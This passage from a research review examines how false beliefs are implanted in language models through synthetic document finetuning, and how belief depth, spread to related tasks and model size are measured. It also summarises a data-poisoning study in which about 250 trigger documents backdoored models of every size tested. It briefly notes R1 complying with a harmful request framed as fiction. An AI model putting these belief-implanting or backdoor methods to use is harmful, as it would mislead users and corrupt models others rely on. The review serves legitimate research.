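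They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different subject, and added 20 subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations from 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. To succeed, a probe therefore had to use a signal that carried over to a new subject, and couldn't just memorise which statements about cakes, for example, were false.

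The implanted true claims are a control. The model learned them from synthetic documents too, so a probe that only detected recent synthetic training would wrongly mark them as false.

The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones. When the researchers removed the implanted true claims from the probes' training data, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff falsehoods, but they still missed some of those and all the after-cutoff ones. SDF evidently leaves traces of synthetic training that a probe can use to detect some implanted claims, but not all of them.

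The before-cutoff failures are stronger evidence than the after-cutoff result, because the before-cutoff claims contradict reports that the model could have seen. The model has no competing version of the after-cutoff events, so there may be no disbelief for a probe to detect.

A successful adversarial probe shows that the model represents the implanted claim differently from true claims. The difference may have nothing to do with truth, so the probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim either. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as a combination of more interpretable features, to break down one probe's direction. Some of the features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or conventional.

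The features for normality probably come from the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise claims that the training text presented as unexpected. The implanted true claims might not fully control for this, since documents about false claims may express more surprise than documents about true ones. Still, a person can find a fact surprising and believe it. The features for hypothetical scenarios are more troubling, because a model that stored the cake claim as a "what if" would not believe it in the ordinary sense.

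If a probe can't distinguish implanted claims from true ones, that doesn't prove the model believes the implanted claims. These probes are linear and use activations from one layer, so they can miss a difference that is nonlinear or spread over several layers. They can also miss a sign of falsehood that is specific to one subject, because they are tested on a subject left out of their training.

It is also unclear how these results change with model size. Slocum and colleagues chose an 8B model to save computation and defend this by saying that belief depth stays constant or increases with scale. But their size comparison used the three direct tests, which mostly measure uptake, so it can't show whether an adversarial probe would identify the same claims more or less easily in a 70B model.

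### Dropped answers and high baselines

The belief rate looks like a simple percentage, but it depends on which answers the researchers leave out. If F answers agree with the false claim and T agree with the truth, a test that drops ambiguous answers reports

belief rate = F/(F + T)

Suppose that a model gives 45 false answers, five true ones and 50 ambiguous ones. The reported rate is 90%, although fewer than half of the answers clearly express the belief. Depending on what lies behind the ambiguous answers, the proportion that reflect the belief could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

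Dropping ambiguous answers matters more because the share dropped differs between conditions. For the 3B model that Churina and colleagues trained, the ambiguity rate fell from 35% when a tenth of the examples were false to 15% when all of them were. They take this as a sign that the model confidently adopts the false answer rather than just becoming confused.

Refusals cause the same problem. When Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about after-cutoff events, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 20%, usually because the event was too recent. The researchers report belief rates only for answered questions. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions with those refusal rates, 40 of the original model's 50 answers and 72 of the fine-tuned model's 80 answers might agree with the false claim. The reported rate would then rise from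 80% to 90%, while the share of all questions that get a false answer would rise from 40% to 72%. Reporting false, true, ambiguous and refused answers separately would avoid the problem.

Tests also differ in how they score an answer that mentions none of the false details. When Slocum and colleagues ask about a claim's consequences, the judge should generally count such an answer as belief in the truth, which lowers the belief rate. When they ask for Fermi estimates (rough numerical estimates), the judge should call it ambiguous, so it is excluded and doesn't affect the rate.

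If a model also scored high before fine-tuning, a high score afterwards can make it look as if fine-tuning implanted the belief. Researchers can correct for the earlier score, but the usual corrections give conflicting results. The table gives an invented example with a plausible news event and the cake claim.

| | News event | Cake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Belief rate before fine-tuning | 75% | 5% |
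| Belief rate after fine-tuning | 90% | 60% |
| Rise in percentage points | 15 | 55 |
| Share of the possible rise | 60% | 58% |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.10 | 3.35 |

The news event has the higher final rate, but the cake claim rose more in both percentage points and log-odds. As a share of the possible rise, the two are almost equal. The final rate suits a researcher who needs a model that reliably states the claim, while the other three measures suit one studying how far training moved the model. Readers can calculate all four if the rates before and after training are published.

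### The pretending model

One way to check any test of belief is to run it on a model that has been told to act as though cakes bake at 450°F. Nobody thinks the instruction changes what the model believes, so if this model scores as high as a fine-tuned one, the test doesn't distinguish belief from pretence.

By this standard, the early tests did badly. In 2025 an independent researcher repeated part of Wang and colleagues' work, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The researcher used versions of the three direct tests and a multiple-choice quiz. The fine-tuning generally worked, but the original model scored 100% on all four tests when a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. It stayed at or near 100% when the researcher added two prompts that Wang and colleagues had used to challenge the belief. The original model also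 outscored the fine-tuned one on every test when it was instead given a prompt with ten examples of answers that went along with absurd falsehoods.

A sceptical prompt did expose the pretending model that Slocum and colleagues tested. The two sets of results may differ because of how the prompts were worded. A model told both to pretend and to be sceptical has to follow one instruction or the other, and a small change in the wording of either could determine which. Relying on a single sceptical prompt to expose pretence would therefore be unwise.

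One alternative is to give the model a reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues described situations where the false answer would cause real harm, so a model trained to avoid harm could not both avoid it and keep up the pretence. On the subtle and before-cutoff claims, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model. Giving the false answer in these situations is better evidence of belief than a high score on plain questions, because the two models behave differently here.

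Before the honey experiment, the same researcher tried the idea with the false claim that bleach makes a good sports drink. The expected pattern, a high score for the fine-tuned model and low scores for the rest, didn't appear. However, another researcher noticed that the fine-tuned model had also scored low on some of the direct tests, so it may never have properly adopted the claim. The method also assumes that a model will drop a role to prevent harm, which isn't always true. In an informal trial, the reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request inside a scenario even when the prompt labelled it as fiction.

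Sutradhar and Roger tested a method that falls between prompting and ordinary SDF. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents with the relevant fact stated in the system prompt, so that it would learn to believe facts it later found there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model dropped the belief when someone argued against it over several turns, a weakness that a test with only plain questions would have missed.

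Pretence could also distort a comparison of model sizes. Larger models are probably better at keeping up a role, so a direct score that rises with size might partly reflect better role-play. An experimenter can check for this by also testing, at every size, a model that is only pretending to believe the claim. If its score rises with size as fast as the fine-tuned model's, the scores are not evidence that larger models believe the claim more.

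## Testing whether the belief spreads to related questions

A language model can sometimes use a fact from its training data to answer a question that doesn't mention the fact. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws the fact from its parameters instead of its prompt. The cake model does this if it writes 450°F into the code for a smart oven when the request doesn't mention temperature.

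In 2023, two studies found that larger models are better at some kinds of out-of-context reasoning but not others. In *Taken out of Context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always replied in German. They asked the models to respond as that chatbot, without showing them any German replies. The models could reply in German if the training text described each chatbot in many different wordings, and larger versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA did better. *The Reversal Curse*, also led by Berglund, found that models trained on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" couldn't say who composed Abyssal Melodies. Larger models did no better, and rewording the training text didn't help.

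Later work found that fine-tuned models can manage some reversals when the relation belongs to a larger structure of connected facts. SDF probably avoids much of the problem anyway, because some of its thousands of documents will mention the temperature before the cake and others the cake before the temperature. A correct answer to "What do bakers make at 450°F?" therefore doesn't show that the model reversed anything.

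### Three tests of generality

Slocum and colleagues test generality, the part of belief depth that concerns related questions, in three ways. One is downstream tasks, in which the claim matters but isn't the subject. For example, they ask the cake model to program a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe, and they supply tools and realistic requirements.

Causal implications questions ask about a consequence of the claim without stating it. For example, one question asks the cake model to recommend temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, where ovens at 450°F would call for stricter precautions.

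Fermi estimates require a longer chain of reasoning. The model estimates a quantity that would differ if the claim were true, such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should assume a shorter oven life and estimate a larger budget.

A judge model then decides whether each answer fits the false version of the world or the true one. On downstream tasks, it must consider whether a model that knew nothing about the claim could have written the same answer just by following the instructions. For example, to test the claim about Fibonacci ratios, the researchers asked models to repair a trading algorithm, and the request mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. Real traders also use Fibonacci levels. A model edited with AlphaEdit designed an alert system around those levels,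 but Slocum and colleagues don't count this as use of the implanted claim, since the design contains nothing from the invented research. The SDF model, by contrast, cited Dr. Marconi's discovery and built her theory into its code.

The judge's rules for Fermi estimates are more questionable. An answer counts towards the false version only if it contains specific false details, such as 450°F or frozen butter. An answer about oven costs that gives no temperature counts as ambiguous, and the researchers drop it. If the cake model assumed a shorter oven life because it believed ovens run hotter, but didn't say so, the test would miss the inference the question was written to detect.

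The opposite error is also possible, because a model can mention the implanted claim without reasoning from it. Slocum and colleagues asked the Fibonacci model to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model listed the implanted claim among the reasons for demand, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and by tuition of $64,350. None of those figures visibly depends on the claim. Even with the document tag and the added web pages, SDF models mention the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model, so a few of these mentions may reflect that habit more than reasoning. Comparing the estimates before and after fine-tuning would be a useful check.

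### Results by plausibility and language

On downstream tasks, the SDF version of Llama 3.3 70B acted on most of the implanted claims; the exceptions were the egregious ones. The smart-oven task is in this hardest group because it uses the cake claim, which is egregious. The implanted claims also affected answers to the causal and Fermi questions, including some that were several logical steps removed from the claim. The false law of gravity, another egregious claim, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. After-cutoff claims also scored high, but those scores are weaker evidence of spread because the original model already tended to favour the false versions.

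These results depend on varied documents, as the comparison with paraphrases showed. Prompting spread the claims to related tasks about as well as SDF did, so generality is only partial evidence that a belief is deep. A model that passes all three tests could still abandon the claim when someone argues against it.

Sutradhar and Roger ran versions of the same tests on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 25 claims and 22 questions about each. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model had to plan a visit to the Canadian capital, name the North American capital with the highest altitude, and estimate how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. This last question takes only about one step of reasoning from the claim, while the bakery budget question takes several, so scores on the two sets of Fermi questions are not directly comparable.

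Sutradhar and Roger were mainly testing their own method, which trains one model to believe facts stated in its prompt. On causal and Fermi questions, this model used egregious, subtle and before-cutoff claims nearly as often as models trained with SDF on only the claim being tested. It fell short on after-cutoff claims in every test. Those are usually the easiest to implant, but the model had no other information about the events, so it tended to name the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger count that as a failure. The difficulty of implanting a class of claims evidently depends on the method as well as on what the model had already learned.

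Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a belief spreads to other languages. They trained on English documents, then translated the open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The SDF model gave the implanted answers as often as it did in English, so the belief isn't tied to the wording of the documents. But the prompted model did equally well, which suggests that the original model could already apply a claim learned in one language to questions in another. Because the translated questions were directly about the claims, the test doesn't show whether a request in Korean for smart-oven code would produce a default of 450°F.

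### Beliefs that change answers but not behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found much less spread. The researchers used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' sentiment on questions directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

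The same study also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. This training shifted the models' opinions less as the questions moved further from the training material, but it still affected their results on a downstream task that measured gender bias. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than implanting facts through documents does.

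This result appears to contradict Slocum and colleagues because the two teams were looking for different effects. Code for a smart oven has to include a temperature, so a false belief about temperature can easily show up in it. But if a model comes to believe that factory farms treat animals worse than it had thought, that belief alone doesn't determine how it answers a request for a chicken recipe. To respond differently, the model would also have to give animal welfare some weight and decide to act on it without being asked. A model can therefore use a new fact wherever a task calls for it and still behave as before when the task depends on values.

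Scoring may also explain some of the gap. If a model completes a downstream task without using either the implanted belief or the true one, Slocum and colleagues leave that task out of the belief rate. A study of overall behaviour change would normally count that outcome as no effect. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked with isolated facts, and safety applications may need larger systems of beliefs or beliefs about what is right. The ICML results suggest that success with the cake claim may not carry over to those applications.

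### Neighbouring beliefs at 3B and 8B

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured spread with a truth probe instead of a judge, in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researcher implanted three false claims, each in a separate copy of each model: the cake claim (40,000 documents), the claim that a dwarf planet called MakeMake II was discovered in 2024 (60,000), and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on one's location (80,000).

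For each claim, the researcher had a language model generate 20 statements that the claim should make more likely but not certain, and then checked them by hand. For the dwarf planet claim, one statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. Another 20 statements negated these, and 20 unrelated statements served as controls.

The probe has a simple construction. If μ₁ is the average activation for a set of true statements and μ₀ is the average for false ones, its direction is

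w = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe gives a reading closer to 1 when a statement's activations lie further along w, which suggests that the model represents the statement as true. The researcher fitted the probe on statements about Spanish words, such as that "y" means "and". In the 8B model, the probe had an average accuracy of 93.5% on statements from other datasets about the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.

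The table gives the average reading before fine-tuning and the change afterwards.

| | 3B before | 3B change | 8B before | 8B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake: the claim | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Cake: consequences | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Cake: negated consequences | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Planet: the claim | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.09 |
| Planet: consequences | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
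| Planet: negated consequences | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics: the claim | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.40 | +0.54 |
| Mathematics: consequences | 0.64 | +0.10 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| Mathematics: negated consequences | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

Readings for the implanted claims rose in all six models. In the 3B model, readings for the consequences of all three claims also rose. In the 8B model, they rose clearly only for the consequences of the mathematics claim. The 3B model's readings also shifted on unrelated statements, while the 8B model's mostly did not. This suggests that the 8B model learned the claims with less effect on its other beliefs.

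The 3B results may exaggerate how far the belief spread, so this difference may not mean that larger models hold implanted beliefs less deeply. In the 3B cake run, readings for the consequences rose by 0.27, but readings for their negations fell by only 0.06. Coherent probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1, but here their average sum went from 0.88 to 1.09. The same model's average reading for plain falsehoods, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, rose from 0.08 to 0.18. Fine-tuning may have pushed the small model's readings towards "true" for many kinds of statement, including those about cakes.

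The 8B model may also have been right not to change some of its readings. Astronomers have found several dwarf planets, and a new one gives little reason to expect schools to rewrite their science curricula within a year. The mathematics claim has much more direct consequences, and it spread in both models. But it had twice as many documents as the cake claim, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claim's content from the effect of the amount of training.

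Across all three claims, the model's confidence in statements about consequences rose most when it started low, and its confidence in negations fell most when it started high. The researcher concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable. However, a reading near 0 has more room to rise, and an unusually extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more moderate one even if nothing has changed. The control statements showed no such pattern, which suggests that these effects don't fully explain the result.

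This is consistent with the finding that implausible claims are harder to implant. In the 8B model, the cake claim gained far more than the dwarf planet claim, but it ended at 0.47, compared with 0.94 for the dwarf planet claim.

Fine-tuning on false claims also made the probe worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones. In the 8B model, the gap between average readings for ordinary true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and it fell by less in the 3B model. Refitting the probe didn't remove the effect. Training the 8B model on conversations about booking trips left the gap unchanged, but training it on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content isn't the only possible cause. The probe was therefore least reliable in the models where the researcher needed it to measure spread. With only two sizes and three claims tested, the difference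 between 3B and 8B is worth following up but doesn't establish an effect of size.

### The same facts learned through different tasks

How widely a model can use a fact may depend on what it had to do with the fact during training. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared ways of teaching models the same 126 facts about events that happened after the models' training data ended, including the 2024 Olympics and the fall of the Assad regime. The facts were true and did not conflict with anything the models knew, so the experiment does not test how well models resist falsehoods.

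The researchers put each fact into four formats and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each format. Depending on the format, the model answered a question about the fact, filled in a blank, translated the fact from French into English, or converted it into JSON, a format for structured data. They then asked the models direct questions, worded differently from the training questions.

Jan and colleagues report that models answered 48% of the direct questions correctly after fine-tuning on question answering, 32% after filling in blanks, 20% after JSON conversion and 17% after translation. However, the question-answering scores they list for five models average 53%. They call this knowledge retention, but they tested the models immediately after fine-tuning, so the scores measure uptake rather than persistence.

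In their view, tasks that demand comprehension lead a model to absorb the content more deeply. A simpler explanation is that these tasks require recall. To answer a question or fill in a blank, the model has to supply something missing from the prompt, so training rewards it for storing that information. In translation, the French sentence already contains the fact, so the model can produce the right English without storing anything, and the same is true of JSON conversion. Question answering also resembles the test, which may be why it beat filling in blanks. SDF documents are closer to the tasks that require recall, because the model usually has no source text to copy the claim from when it first appears.

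The researchers then used what they call generic questions to test whether models could apply a learned fact more broadly. For example, a model that had learned that India beat South Africa by seven runs in cricket's 2024 T20 World Cup final had to list the teams that lost recent finals by the smallest margins. Averaged over the same five models, scores fell from 53% on the more direct questions to 24% on the generic ones after training on question answering, and from 16% to 12% after training on translation. The advantage of question answering therefore shrank from 37 percentage points to 12. Some of the fall may be due to gaps in the models' other knowledge, since a model can know about one final and still fail to list the others.

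*From Style to Facts* similarly found, with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, that training on questions and answers produced much better generalisation than training on documents or articles. But Slocum and colleagues found that training only on an assistant's replies implanted weaker beliefs than training on documents. The results may differ because a few questions can teach a new fact efficiently, while a false claim may need the supporting detail that thousands of varied documents provide. *From Style to Facts* also found that numbers can be harder to retain than categories. If that holds for SDF, the figure of 450°F could be harder to implant than a country's withdrawal from BRICS, even if the two claims were equally plausible.

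### Size and broader use

Jan and colleagues repeated the direct test on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives the percentage of direct questions answered correctly.

| Training task | 1.5B | 3B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 38 | 45 | 63 | 72 |
| Filling in blanks | 28 | 40 | 47 | 56 |
| Conversion to JSON | 20 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Translation | 13 | 14 | 26 | 34 |

Scores rose with size for every task. The larger models knew or guessed more to begin with, with baselines of 15% for the 32B and 72B models and 8% for the 3B model. Even after subtracting these baselines, training on question answering raised the 72B model's score by 57 points and the 3B model's by 37. The training task also mattered a great deal, as the 72B model trained on translation scored lower than the 1.5B model trained on question answering.

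These scores support the expectation that larger models take up new facts more readily, at least when the facts are true and nothing contradicts them. There is less evidence on broader use. Jan and colleagues write that larger models also improved on generic questions but still did much worse on them than on direct ones. They give generic scores for only one Qwen model, the 3B, which fell from 45% to 21% after question answering. Without generic scores for the 32B and 72B models, we can't tell whether the gap narrows with size or both scores rise together.

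Studies of implanted falsehoods also haven't compared model sizes on related questions. Slocum and colleagues compared models from 1B to 72B, but only on direct tests of belief. Sutradhar and Roger leave the effect of size to future work. They suspect that false beliefs may be harder to implant in more capable models because these models have stronger prior knowledge and are better at detecting conflicts with it. To test whether size affects spread, researchers could train every size in one model family until each model gave the implanted answer equally often on plain questions, then give them all the smart-oven, bakery-safety and maintenance-budget tasks.

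## Comparing models of different sizes

Most comparisons of model size use direct tests immediately after fine-tuning, so they mainly measure uptake of the implanted claims. They provide little evidence that larger models resist these claims, but weaknesses in the experiments could hide such resistance.

### Six claims in four model families

In the main comparison, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six false claims in open-weight models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models came from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

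Two of the claims were egregious, two were subtle and two were about events before the cutoff. They were probably the six that the researchers list for another experiment with the same mix. Four of these are the cake claim, the "ignore below" comment, the methane-absorbing Roman concrete and the Kansas amendment. The other two are that Antarctic bedrock would rise 15 metres a year after the ice sheet collapsed, and that a US advisory committee voted 12–0 for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS.

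Belief was already near the ceiling on open-ended questions and stayed roughly flat as models grew, but it rose with size on two-option questions and the side-by-side test. Qwen 3, which can reason at length before answering, showed the same pattern with this reasoning turned on or off.

Because of that ceiling, the open-ended result reveals little about the effect of size. The side-by-side result is more informative because the model reads a full account of the truth before choosing, so a larger model's extra knowledge should help it most there. Belief rose with size in this test, when it should have fallen if knowledge made models more resistant.

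However, small models may also be worse at taking the test. A 1B model that has to read two long texts and pick one may lose track and choose almost at random, which pulls its score towards 50% whatever it believes. Suppose that a model answers from its belief a fraction c of the time and guesses otherwise. If b is the rate at which it would pick the false option when answering from belief, its score is

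score = c·b + (1 − c)/2

Take two models with the same b of 90%. If the small one has a c of 0.40 and the large one a c of 0.95, they score 66% and 88%. The large model seems to believe the claim much more, but it is only better at multiple choice. (These figures are invented.)

The results fit this explanation fairly well. Small models gave the false answer almost as often as large ones in open-ended answers, but picked it less often when it was one of two options. The results would also fit a real difference in how deeply the belief is implanted, with small models more likely to abandon the false answer when the true one is shown. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving each model two-option questions whose answers are stated in the prompt. If the model answers a fraction a of them correctly, c is about 2a − 1, and the formula then gives an estimate of b.

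An average over six claims can also hide opposite trends. If belief in the four more plausible claims rose by 20 points between the smallest and largest model, and belief in the two egregious ones fell by 20, the average would still rise by about 7 points. That is the pattern to expect if larger models are better at both learning claims and rejecting absurd ones.

Slocum and colleagues developed their method by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the strongest belief of the open-weight models. They note that they can't tell whether this model is easy to persuade or whether the method suits it. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 without reasoning sometimes scored about 20% lower on the two-option and side-by-side tests, although differences between families at similar sizes were usually small.

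Choosing the settings for a 70B model matters most for the Llama trend, because it favours the largest Llama model. It explains the flat or rising trends in Gemma and Qwen less well, though the settings might still suit large models of any family better than small ones.

### Claude and GPT models

Wang and colleagues compared models using only egregious claims, which prior knowledge should make the hardest to implant. They fine-tuned three Claude models of increasing capability: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall belief in the claims was roughly the same across the three models.

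Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and they differ in training as well as in scale, so this is better described as a comparison of capability than of size. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT models, and then with a set of models with the same architecture and training corpus that differed only in scale. In every case, scores on the two-option and side-by-side tests stayed flat or rose.

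The set of models that differed only in scale provides the best-controlled evidence on size in this literature. Models in a commercial family often differ in other ways too, for instance because the developer used different data for them or trained the small ones to imitate the large ones. A trend across such a family could come from those choices instead of from parameter count.

Egregious claims tend to score badly on the side-by-side test, and in one of the team's other experiments the "ignore below" claim scored near zero on it. Scores that low can't fall much further, so they could stay flat across model sizes even if larger models resist the claims more. Scores on the two-option test had more room to fall and didn't, which makes that result more useful.

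Slocum and colleagues later tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family in their study. Because OpenAI's service couldn't train on plain documents, the researchers used invented conversations. All the models strongly adopted the claims, and belief rose across the series and was highest in the full GPT-4.1. The researchers conclude that their method works best on the largest and smartest models they tested.

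The training format makes these scores hard to compare with those of the open-weight models. In Llama, training on an assistant's replies worked less well than training on documents, but *From Style to Facts* reports better results from questions and answers in Gemini. The format could therefore have raised or lowered the scores.

The format was the same across the series, so it doesn't directly explain why the full model scored highest. Wang and colleagues, who presented whole documents as replies, also found no decline with scale in GPT models. But neither team could control everything OpenAI's service does during training, and OpenAI hasn't published the parameter counts. The GPT-4.1 result shows that a more capable model can take up false claims very well, but it doesn't show how uptake depends on size.

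### False statements mixed with true ones

The *Layer of Truth* experiments used smaller models and gave a less clear result. Churina and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts. They varied the share of examples that gave a false answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for hockey. They then measured the flip rate, which is how often a model gave the false answer they had chosen.

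| Share of examples that were false | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% across the four sizes |
| 50% | Over 60% for most sizes; 63% for the 0.5B model and 66% for the 7B |
| 90–100% | 79–91% across the four sizes |

The share of false examples affected the flip rate far more than model size did. The 3B model had the lowest flip rate at every share, and the 7B model had the highest when nearly all the examples were false. Churina and colleagues conclude that larger models weren't consistently more resistant, and their results don't show that larger models were consistently more susceptible either.

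It would be a mistake to read much into the 3B model's apparent resilience. If each fact counts once, the difference between 63% and 66% is fewer than two facts out of 52, and the whole range from 79% to 91% is about six. With 52 facts and a flip rate near 65%, the standard error of one rate is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 52) ≈ 0.066

or almost 7 percentage points. Testing every model on the same facts makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests, but another run could easily put the four sizes in a different order.

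The learning rate may also have varied with model size. When the researchers trained the 0.5B model only on false examples, it learned quickly at a rate of 0.0005 before levelling off, but at 0.000005 it did not reach a comparable level in one pass through the data. They chose 0.0001 as the standard rate. However, the runs they list for a question-by-question comparison include 0.5B models trained at three other rates and a 1.5B model trained at 0.00002, while all the 3B runs used 0.0001. If the flip rates come from those runs, comparing them across model sizes also partly compares learning rates.

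A 0.5B model may also get some of these questions wrong before any false training, and occasionally its wrong answer will be the one the researchers chose. The conditions they list all include at least 10% false examples, so there is no run on clean text alone that would allow these initial errors to be subtracted. If small models start with more errors, the final flip rates overstate their susceptibility to the training.

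The choice of fact seems to have had a more consistent effect than model size. Largely the same facts were easiest and hardest to change in the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models. For example, the answer to "What animal runs the fastest?" changed easily, while the name for a doctor who cuts into the body and the year of a great influenza epidemic were stable. Churina and colleagues suggest that models readily relearn common, concrete facts and hold on to specialised ones. That would count against the idea that better-known facts are harder to displace, but the explanation is weak, since "surgeon" is hardly a specialised word. The choice of false answer may matter as much as the choice of fact, because some false answers are closer to the truth than others.

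These results are not directly comparable with those of Slocum and colleagues. The *Layer of Truth* corpus pairs false statements with true ones, so training on a 50% mixture probably included direct contradictions of the claim. In SDF, the added web pages are mostly about other subjects. Slocum and colleagues also used far more text per claim, about 20 million tokens. One *Layer of Truth* run lasted at least 11,610 steps of at most 1,024 tokens, which is up to about 12 million tokens by that step, or about 230,000 per fact if divided evenly.

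The smaller dose was enough to change many answers, probably because each false fact only replaced one correct word or number with a wrong one. An SDF claim involves a whole story, and its tests cover much of that story. Neither study found a clear protective effect of size, but one covered a fairly narrow range of sizes at the lower end, and the other tested only six claims.

In a shorter account of the project for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Churina and colleagues describe training all of a model's parameters as well as training small adapters. They also describe measuring how far clean data reverses a changed answer, which would help show whether implanted beliefs persist. They report that beliefs are strikingly unstable under continued pretraining, but give no figures by model size. They also ask whether an activation direction that tracks truth in a small model can steer a larger one.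 If it can, researchers could compare internal representations across sizes without relying entirely on a separate probe for each model.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model hardly depends on the model's size. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid documents in the training data that paired a short trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt.

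The researchers also scaled the training data with the number of parameters, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents had about the same effect on the larger models despite being a much smaller share of their data, so the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

If the training corpora in *Layer of Truth* were all the same length, a model trained on 50% false examples saw five times as many of them as a model trained on 10%. The flip rate might have risen because the model saw more false examples, because they made up a larger share of the corpus, or both. An experimenter could test this by keeping the false examples fixed and adding clean ones.

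The 250-document figure may not apply to implanted beliefs, because it comes from training a triggered behaviour, which is a different thing to learn. The trigger phrase is rare or absent in ordinary text, so the poisoned documents are almost the only evidence about what follows it, and nothing the model has already learned contradicts them. The cake documents, by contrast, have to outweigh many real recipes, which a larger model has probably learned better.

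A trigger also works only where it appears. The model can produce normal text everywhere else, and its gibberish doesn't affect what it says about other subjects. A belief has to affect answers without a special phrase in the prompt, and it should carry over to related tasks such as writing smart-oven code or listing burn precautions. If the cake model recommended 450°F only when the prompt contained "DOCTAG", it would have learned a trigger rather than a belief in the sense used here.

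The poisoning result is more relevant to claims that nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts, such as invented events after the training cutoff. It suggests that larger models might not need many more documents than small ones to learn such claims. It gives little guidance on the cake claim, because researchers are looking for resistance that comes from existing knowledge, and a trigger doesn't have to overcome that knowledge.

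### Matching the training

A fair comparison uses several sizes of one model family, ideally with the same architecture and pretraining data. With only two sizes, researchers can't tell a steady trend from the effect of one odd model, such as the 3B model in *Layer of Truth*. Every model should be trained on the same synthetic documents and web pages, in the same order and the same number of times.

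Models of different sizes may need different learning rates, even though using the same rate looks fairer. Large models usually train best with smaller steps than small models do. A rate chosen for the 70B model may therefore be too low for the 1B model, which would learn slowly and seem resistant to the implanted belief. If the rate is chosen for the 1B model instead, the 70B model may become unstable and lose other abilities.

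A better procedure is to tune the learning rate separately for each model size, trying the same number of rates for each. The experimenter would set aside a few claims for tuning and pick the rate that implants them best without lowering scores on a general test by more than an agreed amount. Churina and colleagues tracked such a test, the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, during training. The experimenter would then implant the claims of interest at the chosen rates. Tuning on those same claims would exaggerate the results, especially for whichever size was tuned the most, which is a problem for a method developed on Llama 3 70B.

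It also makes sense to use a working recipe unchanged on a bigger model to find out whether it transfers. But a drop in belief would then show only that the recipe needs adjusting, not that the claim is harder to implant in the bigger model.

The number of documents also needs to vary, because 40,000 may be enough to bring every size close to the ceiling on a plausible claim. One way around this is to fit a curve to the belief rates that each model reaches with different numbers of documents:

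belief rate = 1/(1 + (N₅₀/N)²)

Here N is the number of documents and N₅₀ is the number at which the belief rate reaches 50%. The exponent of 2 is only for illustration, and an experimenter would estimate it from the data. Suppose that N₅₀ is 3,000 for a large model and 6,000 for a small one. After 5,000 documents, their belief rates are 74% and 41%. After 40,000, the rates are 99% and 98%, and anyone who looked only at those would report that size made no difference. Comparing N₅₀ shows that the large model needs half as many documents to reach 50%.

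Comparisons between models of different sizes should also keep the results of different tests separate. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of the work by Wang and colleagues, argues that the choice of metrics is the core problem in this field because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could check. These tendencies may change differently with size, as the open-ended and side-by-side results suggest.

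### The size of the adapter

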